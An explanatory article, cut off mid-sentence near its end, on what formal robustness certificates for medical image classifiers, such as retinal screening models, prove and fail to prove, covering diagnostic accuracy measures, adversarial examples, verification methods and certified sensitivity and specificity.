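# What a formal robustness guarantee for a diagnostic classifier promises clinically

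## Diagnostic tests and robustness certificates: the basic terms

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's output for one particular input stays the same under every change within a stated set. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Computer scientists devised these proofs to protect image recognition against deliberate tampering, and some now apply them to medical images. A hospital may encounter them as a vendor's claim that its model for finding eye disease in retinal photographs is "provably robust". The hospital then has to work out what this means for its patients, particularly whether fewer of them will receive a wrong result.

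Software that produces such proofs is already on the market. MathWorks' *Verification and Validation for AI* presents a library that lets a developer pick one test image and a type of alteration. These define a set of altered images far too large to test individually, and the software uses formal methods to check whether the network keeps the same class label for all of them. The result concerns one network and one image. Relating it to patients takes several more steps, and most of the terms for those steps come from the study of medical tests.

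A *diagnostic classifier* assigns a patient's image, signal or record to a diagnostic category, often just disease or no disease. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists typical uses such as screening chest X-rays for lung disease, retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and brain MRI for neurological disorders. Its classifiers are neural networks, whose developers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels on a set of training images. The network turns pixel values into a score, and the classifier reports disease when the score exceeds an *operating threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

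### Counting right and wrong results

A hypothetical retinal screening classifier is designed to detect referable diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the retina's small blood vessels, severe enough (moderate or worse) that the patient should see an eye specialist. The vendor tested it on 1,000 images, 500 from people with referable disease and 500 from people without it. It classified 460 images correctly in each group.

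"Right" presupposes some source of truth. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, call this source the *reference standard* and define it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It might be a biopsy. In the hypothetical retinal example it is grading by experts, who can of course be mistaken. The guideline also asks every such study to print a cross tabulation of the test's results against the reference standard's, and for the hypothetical classifier it looks like this:

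| | Referable disease, by the reference standard | No referable disease, by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports disease | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Classifier reports no disease | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, which is 460 of 500, or 92%, in the first column. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative, which is also 92%, in the second column. The *predictive values* come from the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, again 460 of 500, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. *Prevalence* is the share of tested people who have the disease, here 500 of 1,000, or 50%.

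All four measures of accuracy come to 92% only because of the round numbers used here, and this coincidence hides a difference that matters to patients. A patient with a positive result does not yet know whether they have the disease, which is what the columns record. They need to know what share of the people in the positive row have it.

The hospital plans to use the hypothetical classifier on 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 (5%) have referable disease and 95,000 do not. Each row of the table includes people from both columns, so the predictive values change with prevalence even if the classifier behaves the same way. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, call this dependence well known for the positive predictive value. They add that sensitivity and specificity can also change, depending on how ill the people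 with the disease are and what other conditions the people without it have. This is called the spectrum effect.

*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures to compare with the hypothetical table. The study, at a hospital in Lodi, in northern Italy, compared a commercial classifier called DAIRET with the grading of one experienced ophthalmologist, who did not see the software's output, in 1,051 people attending routine screening. Only 25 of them (2.4%) had referable retinopathy. The classifier flagged all 25, along with 246 people who did not have it. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 76.0%, and its positive predictive value 9.2%, so about one flagged patient in eleven had referable retinopathy. The sensitivity estimate is somewhat uncertain because it is based on only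 25 people, and its reported 95% confidence interval extends down to 86.3%.

The same study also shows how much sensitivity and specificity depend on the target condition. Of the 246 false alarms, 85 came from patients with mild retinopathy. When Vassallo and colleagues counted retinopathy of any grade as the target, the same 271 flags gave a sensitivity of 59.5% and a specificity of 81.4%. A sensitivity therefore means little unless its target condition and reference standard are stated.

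The 92% in the hypothetical example is an ordinary figure for this kind of product. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, pooled ten datasets with 45,785 patients and found a sensitivity of 95.33% and a specificity of 92.01%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for a slightly different target, in a group where 23.8% had the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration based its first authorization of a system that diagnoses without a clinician on that trial.

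### Adversarial examples and the demand for proof

None of these figures measures what happens when somebody alters the image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that networks classified correctly and used optimization to search for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a wrong answer. For every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images *adversarial examples*. Networks with a different design or different training images also misclassified many of them.

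Ordinary testing tends to miss adversarial examples. In the same experiments, about half of the handwritten digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them barely readable, but none were after much smaller changes chosen by the search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness mainly to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. A linear score is a weighted sum over all the pixels, so tiny changes that each push the score toward the wrong answer can add up to a large effect across an image's many pixels, while random changes mostly cancel out.

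Medical classifiers share the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect referable retinopathy, the same task as in the hypothetical example, and it classified 91.0% of unaltered test images correctly. Their attack program then computed which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error and moved all the pixels slightly that way, keeping each within 0.02 of its starting value. After 20 such steps, accuracy was 0% and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%, though the images looked unchanged to a human eye. Keeping the network secret would not have helped much. Images altered using a separately trained network of the same design reduced the first network's accuracy to 0.01%. The paper also argues that people would have reasons to try such attacks.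 For instance, an insurer might want fewer patients to qualify for eye surgery.

For some years, researchers kept breaking the many defences that others proposed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, none of which came with a proof. Seven of them relied on disrupting the attacker's calculation without removing the adversarial examples themselves, and attacks designed to account for this could get around them. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, remarked that many of that conference's defences had been broken before reviewers had finished reading the papers.

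Testing a classifier with attacks can't show how high its error could go. If an attack succeeds on 10% of images, the worst-case error is at least 10%, but a better attack might succeed on more. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, set out to compute an upper bound. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, with an error of 4.2% on unaltered images, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The true worst-case error might be well below that. At about the same time, Wong and Kolter used a different calculation and a larger network to lower the bound to 5.8% for the same task and size of change.

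### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to a defined set of changed inputs, called the *perturbation set*. This is usually every image within a certain distance, the *radius*, of the original. Distance is commonly measured as L∞ or L2. L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so an L∞ radius of 0.1 permits every pixel to change by up to 0.1 at once. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels, so an L2 radius permits a large change to a few pixels or a small change to all of them. The term "certificate" covers both strict proofs and bounds with a small, stated probability of error.

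Write $F(x)$ for the category that the classifier reports for image $x$, and $r$ for the radius. The certificate for $x$ then has the form

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r.$$

Because the statement covers every member of the set, a single exception makes it false, however unlikely anyone is to encounter it. Zhang and colleagues study a weaker property, the probability that a randomly drawn change leaves the prediction correct, because they think it is closer to medical practice than the worst case. The certificate also covers only the reported category, $F(x)$. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalCErt* that existing methods deal almost exclusively with the category, and that a classifier can keep the same answer while its stated confidence rises or falls substantially.

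The vendor of the hypothetical retinal classifier has tried to certify all 1,000 test images at one fixed radius. Of the 460 diseased images that the classifier got right, 430 are certified, as are 410 of the 460 healthy images it got right. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified at the given radius, which here is 840 of 1,000, or 84%. This is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on these images under attacks within that radius. If an attacker altered all 1,000 images, each within the radius, the classifier would still detect at least 430 of the 500 diseased eyes (86%) and clear at least 410 of the 500 healthy ones (82%).

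Of the remaining 160 images, the classifier was right on 80, 30 diseased and 50 healthy, but those answers have no certificate. Either some small change to the image would flip the answer, or the method was too weak to prove that none would. The classifier was wrong on the other 80, and some of those answers may also have certificates. Certified accuracy would not show this because it counts only correct answers.

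### One image or a population

A wrong answer can have a certificate because the formula above compares the classifier's output with its own output on a neighbouring image, not with a reference standard. Wong and Kolter note that an image can pass their check while the network "could still be predicting the wrong class". For this reason, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the usual description of a certified radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. They argue that it bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class, and that class may be the correct one. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. In retinal screening, it might report "no disease" for every photograph. Every photograph would then get a certificate at any radius, and the sensitivity would be zero.

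Sensitivity has a different shape. If $X$ is the image of a person drawn at random from some population and $Y$ is what the reference standard finds in that person, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = P\big(F(X) = \text{disease} \mid Y = \text{disease}\big).$$

This formula involves the truth and a population but no altered copies, because each person contributes one image and gets one result. Diagnostic accuracy is therefore measured across people, using each image as it was taken. A certificate instead covers all the small variants of one person's image, most of which no camera will ever take. Certified accuracy combines the two approaches by checking all the small variants of each image and then counting over a set of labelled images, such as the vendor's 1,000 in the hypothetical example.

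When the hospital screens the planned 100,000 people, the software can try to certify each photograph as soon as it is taken, because the calculation requires only the network and the image. But nobody can tell whether the photograph would count towards certified accuracy or sensitivity until a reference standard has supplied its label.

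## How a robustness certificate is computed

A perturbation set can be everything within some radius of an image, but it can also be, for example, all versions of a photograph between two levels of brightness. Whatever the shape of the set $S(x)$ around an image $x$, certifying $x$ means proving that $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$. Even for tiny images, there are too many members to test one by one. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 grey image may stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, there are $3^{784}$ versions, a number with 375 digits. A verifier, the software that attempts the proof, therefore has to calculate with the whole set at once.

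The attempt can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the claim, which certifies the image. It may find a counterexample, an image in the set that gets a different class. Or it may run out of time or precision and return "unknown". VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, includes sample code that handles all three outcomes for a classifier of organs on CT or MRI slices. The code first checks that the network classifies the unaltered slice correctly. It then tries two extreme versions, with every pixel as dark or as bright as the set allows, because either might be a counterexample and both are quick to run. It starts the time-consuming calculation only if both keep the right class. If that returns "unknown", the code suggests a smaller radius or a slower, exact method.

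*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) distinguishes complete verifiers, which settle every case given enough time, from incomplete ones, which are faster but sometimes fail to certify a robust image. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method settles every case in a manageable time as networks grow. The vendor of the hypothetical retinal classifier should be able to say how many of its 80 correct but uncertified answers had counterexamples and how many were unknown, since only the counterexamples reveal a weakness in the classifier.

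### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an image with two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and let each move by up to 0.1. A toy network computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5),$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network reports class 2 when the margin $h_2 - h_1$ is positive. For the original image $h_1 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, so the margin is 0.3 and the answer is class 2. To certify it, a verifier has to show that the margin stays above zero for every allowed pair of pixel values.

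Interval propagation, the simplest method, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Here $x_1$ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and $x_2$ in [0.3, 0.5], so $x_1 - x_2$ lies in [0, 0.4] and $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ in [0.3, 0.7]. Neither range includes negative numbers, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lower bound on the margin is the smallest $h_2$ minus the largest $h_1$, or $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$. This is below zero, so the outcome is "unknown".

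No real image has that margin, though. $h_1$ reaches 0.4 only if $x_1$ is 0.7, and $h_2$ falls to 0.3 only if $x_1$ is 0.5. The intervals have lost the fact that both quantities depend on the same pixel. Keeping the variables in the calculation restores it:

$$h_2 - h_1 = (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2 - 0.5 \ge 2(0.3) - 0.5 = 0.1.$$

The first pixel cancels out, the margin can't drop below 0.1, and the image is certified.

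Real tools lose precision in the same way. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which uses star sets to keep track of shared variables. A star set represents many images as one central image plus adjustable amounts of some fixed patterns, with linear limits on the amounts. The same amounts appear in every later layer, so the method preserves dependencies like the one on $x_1$. The team compared NNV with the MathWorks library on 40 test problems for a network with only five inputs that gives turn advice to aircraft. The library's interval bounds, its only option for that kind of property, proved none. Star sets proved 19, taking less than a second each on average. On a digit classifier, where the library could use a more precise method, both tools certified all 25 test images at every radius tried.

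### Relaxation, case splitting and constraint solving

At a radius of 0.1, the toy network was easy to verify because neither ReLU could switch between its two behaviours. If each pixel can instead change by up to 0.14, $z = x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, so $h_1$ equals $z$ for some of the allowed images and zero for others. Such a ReLU is called unstable.

Linear relaxation replaces the bent graph of an unstable ReLU with a region that has straight sides and contains it. If $z$ lies between $l$ (negative) and $u$ (positive), the region is

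$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) use these three constraints to verify a network that outlines kidneys. In the toy case, the upper limit becomes $h_1 \le \tfrac{6}{7}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.08)$. Substituting it into the margin and taking the worst corner, $x_1 = 0.46$ and $x_2 = 0.26$, gives a lower bound of −0.02. This is much tighter than the −0.26 from intervals, but the result is still "unknown" because the region includes points that the real ReLU never produces.

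Branch and bound removes those points by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and the margin is $2x_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.02. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.22. Both bounds are positive, so the image is certified at 0.14 too. At 0.2 the certificate fails because the set contains a counterexample, the image (0.6, 0.2), which has a margin of −0.1.

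| Radius | Lowest margin by intervals | By linear relaxation | After splitting into cases | Best available outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | certified |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | certified |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | counterexample |

Splitting an unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so splitting 20 of them can produce about a million. Good verifiers therefore try to split as rarely as possible. The best known of these is α,β-CROWN. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, tightens them by numerical optimization (the α part), and adds the conditions from each split to the bounds (the β part). It won the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main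 track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

Marabou and similar tools treat the proof as constraint solving. They encode the allowed pixel values, the network's equations and, for each ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, the condition that either $z \le 0$ and $h = 0$, or $z \ge 0$ and $h = z$. They then require the margin to be zero or negative and search for values that satisfy every constraint. Any solution is a candidate counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the image is certified. Mixed-integer programming works the same way, using a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable ReLU. Some tools combine methods from different families. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and the constraint solver NeuralSAT uses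 approximate bounds to discard impossible cases early.

Verifying a set of images takes hours even for small networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen worked with classifiers for handwritten digits and 32 × 32 colour photographs. Checking a set of images one by one took 13 hours on average, and their system, which verifies similar images together, reduced that to 5 hours.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six such networks, based on verification with α,β-CROWN and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On 32 × 32 photographs, one network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 66.0% were both correctly classified and certified at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The same design trained for a radius of 8/255 classified only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. A loss of accuracy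 on that scale would rule out most screening uses, even with a certificate.

The developer also has to redo the proofs whenever it retrains the network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. With five minutes per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 images per network at an L∞ radius of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The best and worst networks differed by 83 points. A vendor that updates its classifier therefore can't assume that the certification rate is still about the same, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

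### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. Instead, it builds a new classifier around it. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each copy, and reports the class that comes up most often. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

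$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ with the largest } P\big(F(x + \delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions largely overlap and the vote can't change much. The certified radius is the largest change for which the same class is guaranteed to win, even if the vote shifts as much as it can.

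Suppose there are two classes and a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, more than half, gets "disease". Now shift the image by a distance $s$. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the base classifier for which the share falls fastest. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with "no disease" on the far side. Then only the noise along the direction of the shift matters, and this is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance $t$ from $x$, then $p = \Phi(t/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Hence $t = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the shift the share is $\Phi((t-s)/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $s$ is less than $t$. The certified L2 radius is therefore

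$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p = 0.9$ this gives 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

The true $p$ is unknown, so the software uses a lower confidence bound estimated from the sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class and the permitted error probability is 0.001, the bound is the $p$ for which 1,000 agreements in a row would have a probability of 0.001. That value is 0.9931, which gives a radius of about 0.62. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius would be 0.80, so ten times the computation increases it by less than a third. A larger σ helps more, but the base classifier then makes more mistakes because the images are noisier. The error probability applies to each image separately. If the hospital in the retinal example certified all of its hypothetical 100,000 patients' photographs, it should allow for up to about 100 certificates based on an overestimate of $p$.

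The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. If the vendor of the hypothetical retinal classifier measured 92% sensitivity and specificity on the original network and then certified a smoothed version, those figures would not describe the certified classifier. To rely on the certificate, the hospital would have to run the smoothed version, including its added noise, and would need sensitivity and specificity measured on that version.

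*PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, shows how much smoothing can reduce accuracy. It applied smoothing to medical vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to short text descriptions. The images were 224 × 224 pixels, a realistic size for a classifier, and each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001. An unmodified pathology model performed poorly on noisy images. On slides of colon tissue with nine classes, only 20.8% of test images were correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 0.5. Keeping the network fixed and adjusting only the text side, using 16 labelled images per class with noise added, raised that figure to 52.2%. After this adjustment, the figure was 78.2% at a radius of 0.1 and 17.6% at 1.5. The noise level needed for the largest radii reduced accuracy on unaltered slides to 50.4%, compared with 81.2%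 at the lowest levels.

Their best results, 74.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 45.6% at 1.5, come from also readjusting the text for each test image. These results deserve some caution because the derivation above assumes one fixed base classifier, whereas readjusting the text for an altered image would produce a slightly different one. Strictly speaking, the certificate for the original image doesn't cover that case. Even this version correctly classified only 69.4% of unaltered chest X-rays in a two-class COVID task, which is too low for a diagnostic product.

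### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. If the margin between the top class and each other class can change by at most $L$ per unit of L2 distance, and the smallest margin for an image is $m$, no alteration smaller than $m/L$ can change the predicted class.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives $L$ layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's operator norm is the most it can stretch any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the norms of all layers but the last bounds how much those layers can magnify the difference between two images. $L$ is this product multiplied by the length of the difference between the final layer's weights for the two classes.

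In the toy network, the first layer stretches every vector by exactly √2, and the final step from $(h_1, h_2)$ to the margin contributes another factor of √2. Multiplying these gives $L = 2$, and dividing the margin of 0.3 by $L$ gives a certified radius of 0.15. This radius is exact, since lowering $x_2$ by 0.15 brings the margin to zero. In a deep network, the product of the layers' stretch factors is usually far too large, because no single alteration gets the maximum stretch in every layer. Developers who want useful radii therefore have to keep $L$ small during training.

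Lipschitz methods are fast once the software has computed $L$, which it does only once. Tobler and colleagues then needed about 8 milliseconds per image, whatever the size of the network. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 units, they certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at an L2 radius of 0.3. On 32 × 32 photographs, computing the bounds took hours, and 35.95% of images were both classified correctly and certified at a radius of 0.141. Cullen and colleagues note that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing but work with fewer network designs and often give smaller radii.

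$L$ must be a true upper bound, and this is easy to get wrong. Power iteration, a common way to compute operator norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small and radii that are too large. Tobler and colleagues used a method that approaches it from above and checked their code with a program verifier. They also found bugs in an earlier certifier. By rescaling the weights of an ordinary, non-robust digit network, they got the certifier to report that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

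### Estimating the reachable outputs from samples

Tracking every possible image through a large network with star sets takes too long or too much memory, so NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on random members of the perturbation set and trains a simpler model to imitate the outputs. It then measures the simpler model's errors on another random sample and widens the predicted set of outputs to allow for them, using a statistical technique called conformal inference. Last, it checks whether the widened set contains any unwanted output.

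The result comes with two probabilities, both 99.9% in the test that Tumlin and colleagues report. With at least 99.9% confidence in the calibration sample, a new random image from the set has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output inside the predicted range. Each proof for an object detector needed 9,230 calibration samples and took 111 to 132 seconds. The detector had to keep finding its object when every pixel could change by 1/255. Computing time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image, not on its number of unstable ReLUs.

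This guarantee is much weaker than the certificates above. It allows up to one random alteration in a thousand to produce an output outside the predicted range, and an attacker would look for those alterations. Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but only to estimate $p$. If that estimate holds, its certificate covers every image within the radius, including the ones an attacker would choose. The NNV3 result is better suited to accidental changes than to attacks, provided that those changes resemble the random alterations used in the calculation.

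### What has been verified on medical images

So far, strict proofs for medical images have only covered images much smaller than clinical scans. Stuart and Duggirala, who believe theirs was the first robustness verification on medical imaging data, trained a network to mark which parts of a three-dimensional scan belong to a kidney. They shrank the scans to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The network still had about 460,000 ReLUs, and it gave a separate answer for each of the 32,768 voxels, which makes the task harder than a single diagnosis. They couldn't get α,β-CROWN to work on the network, and the tool's developers confirmed that they had never tested it on three-dimensional inputs.

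Their own tool, running on a 32-core computer with a fast graphics card, took 44 minutes per scan when only one or two voxels could darken slightly. When 50 voxels could darken by up to 0.5%, it took 35 hours. One run in which a small patch could vary took 159 hours, others hadn't finished after a week, and some ran out of memory. The number of voxels allowed to change affected the running time at least as much as the size of the network did.

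The usual size in research is 128 × 128 × 128, or 64 times as many voxels. The team's goal is 512 × 512 × 512, or 4,096 times as many, which they estimate would need at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency. They also say that clinics do not use networks of the size they verified.

The general-purpose tools have had little testing on medical images. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition includes medical images, and several use 32 × 32 photographs. One includes VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters that takes 224 × 224 images, but some of its 18 problems let only one pixel vary. Vision transformers, a newer type of network built around a mechanism called attention, appear only in small versions with two or three layers, and NNV3 doesn't support attention yet.

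Both methods that have run on larger medical networks use random sampling. Hussein and colleagues used smoothing to certify 224 × 224 pathology slides and X-rays in 1.9 seconds each, after 40 seconds of preparation. Another smoothing method, which first cleans the noisy copies with an image-generating model, took 4 minutes and 40 seconds per image. Tumlin and colleagues used their probabilistic mode for large networks that outline the lungs on chest X-rays, for which exact verification was infeasible. If a vendor says that a full-size retinal classifier is "provably robust", the proof probably relies on smoothing, or applies to a smaller or specially trained network.

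## Reading a certificate: what is proved and what is assumed

The vendor of the hypothetical retinal classifier can use "certified" to describe both certified accuracy on its 1,000 labelled test images and a certificate for a new patient's unlabelled photograph. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call these post-training and inference-time certification and give each its own theorem. A certificate on a patient's result means only that the classifier would give the same answer, right or wrong, to every image within the radius. Someone who has read that 84% of the test images were certified might wrongly take it to mean that the diagnosis has an 84% chance of being right.

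### What a certificate adds for one patient

The classifier reported 40 of the 500 diseased eyes in the hypothetical test set as healthy, and any number of those wrong answers might have certificates. If none do, all 410 certified "no disease" results are correct. If all 40 do, then 40 of 450 certified "no disease" results are wrong, or 8.9%, which is slightly worse than the 8.0% for all "no disease" results. The 84% figure doesn't show how many of the wrong answers are certified, but the vendor has the labels and could count them.

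Cullen and colleagues base their objection on this gap. They state as a theorem that a right or a wrong answer can have a certificate of any size, so having one doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image. They describe a classifier that always gives the same answer with a fixed score of 0.75. With σ at 0.25, the smoothing formula would give every photograph a radius of 0.17, whatever the photograph shows.

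A successful attack can also produce a certified image. An attacker could alter the photograph of a diseased eye until the classifier outputs "no disease", then keep going in the same direction until all the images near the altered one also get "no disease". The verifier would then certify the altered image. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can currently act on. They also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the region where no class change exists, and they want only trusted users to see the certificates.

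Mangal and colleagues defend certification because it still rules out one kind of failure. Suppose the hospital receives a photograph $x'$ and certifies it at radius $r$. If somebody had produced $x'$ by altering an original $x$ by no more than $r$, the certificate would also cover $x$, so the classifier would have given the original the same answer. That answer may be wrong, but tampering of that size didn't cause the error.

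The two positions are compatible if we account for the size of the attack. If an alteration changed the answer, any certificate for the altered image must have a radius smaller than the alteration. Otherwise it would cover the original image, which gets a different answer. Certified adversarial examples therefore come only from attackers who alter the image by more than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker whose limit is known. They still dispute whether a user can know that limit, which no calculation on the network can settle. For example, somebody with write access to the hospital's image archive could replace the whole photograph.

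The limit also depends on the distance measure. Cullen and colleagues give the rule that an L2 radius $r$ on an image with $d$ pixel values guarantees an L∞ radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.0013 to every value at once. That is about a third of one grey level, so shifting every value by a full grey level falls outside the guarantee.

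### Acting on a missing certificate

Mangal and colleagues describe systems that withhold an answer, or pass the image to a person, whenever certification fails. They point out that a failed certification guarantees nothing, and that an attacker can make the system less useful by causing certification to fail.

The hospital can estimate how much work such a rule would give its human graders. In the hypothetical test set, 6% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones had correct answers without certificates. A further 8% of each group had wrong answers, which may or may not have certificates. If the planned 100,000 patients, 5,000 of them with referable disease, gave the same rates, the graders would receive between 9,800 and 17,800 photographs. The classifier would miss 400 people with referable disease, and the graders would see between none and all of them. The workload would be lowest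 if every wrong answer had a certificate, but the rule would then be useless, because the graders would see only photographs the classifier had already got right.

There is some reason to expect better than that. Mangal and colleagues cite work on camera-based control systems in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on images where their answers were stable. Cullen and colleagues say attacked images may get smaller radii because they tend to lie near a boundary between classes, but call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. The vendor of the retinal classifier can check by counting how many of the classifier's 80 wrong answers have certificates.

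### Certified sensitivity and specificity

With labels available, a certificate supports a stronger claim, which is more useful when made separately for diseased and healthy eyes. *Certified sensitivity* is the share of diseased test images that the classifier reports as diseased and certifies, and *certified specificity* is the corresponding share of healthy ones. For the hypothetical classifier, they are 430 of 500 (86%) and 410 of 500 (82%), which average to the 84% in the vendor's claim.

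Both are lower bounds, because the count treats every uncertified image as one that an attacker can turn into an error. Mangal and colleagues prove that an attacker who alters images within the radius can't push a population's accuracy below its certified accuracy. The same argument, applied only to people with the disease, gives the lower bound for sensitivity.

The theorem assumes that the true diagnosis stays the same throughout the radius and that images with different true diagnoses lie at least two radii apart. It also assumes that the labels and the certifier's calculations are correct. A vendor's summary may leave out these assumptions. Mangal and colleagues consider the separation realistic because it holds in standard image collections, but most of those collections are not medical.

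The 86% also describes only the 500 images tested, so extending it to other patients requires statistical inference. Hoeffding's inequality, which Mangal and colleagues suggest, assumes that the test images are independent draws from the population of interest. With 500 diseased images, it places the population's certified sensitivity within 6.1 percentage points of 86%, with 95% confidence. More exact methods narrow this margin to about 3 points. Neither margin is guaranteed to hold if the hospital's patients differ from the people in the vendor's test set.

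A pooled figure can hide very poor certified sensitivity. All three hypothetical results below have a certified accuracy of 84%, but only the first is for the vendor's classifier.

| Hypothetical test set | Diseased images correct and certified | Healthy images correct and certified | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's set | 430 of 500 (86%) | 410 of 500 (82%) | 84% |
| Same set, certificates distributed differently | 380 of 500 (76%) | 460 of 500 (92%) | 84% |
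| A set with 5% prevalence | 0 of 50 (0%) | 840 of 950 (88%) | 84% |

In the last case the certificates don't rule out an attack that makes the classifier miss every diseased eye. This barely changes the pooled figure because 95% of the images are healthy. Any test set that resembles a screening population will have this problem, so the hospital needs the two counts for each group.

### A published certificate, term by term

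Fillioux and colleagues offer a certificate for something other than the reported category, namely calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for instance, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Their method sorts images into bins by confidence. For each bin $k$ it compares the share of correct answers, $A_k$, with the average confidence, $P_k$. The difference is the bin's miscalibration, and the certificate is meant to limit it for every alteration δ with an L2 size of at most $R$:

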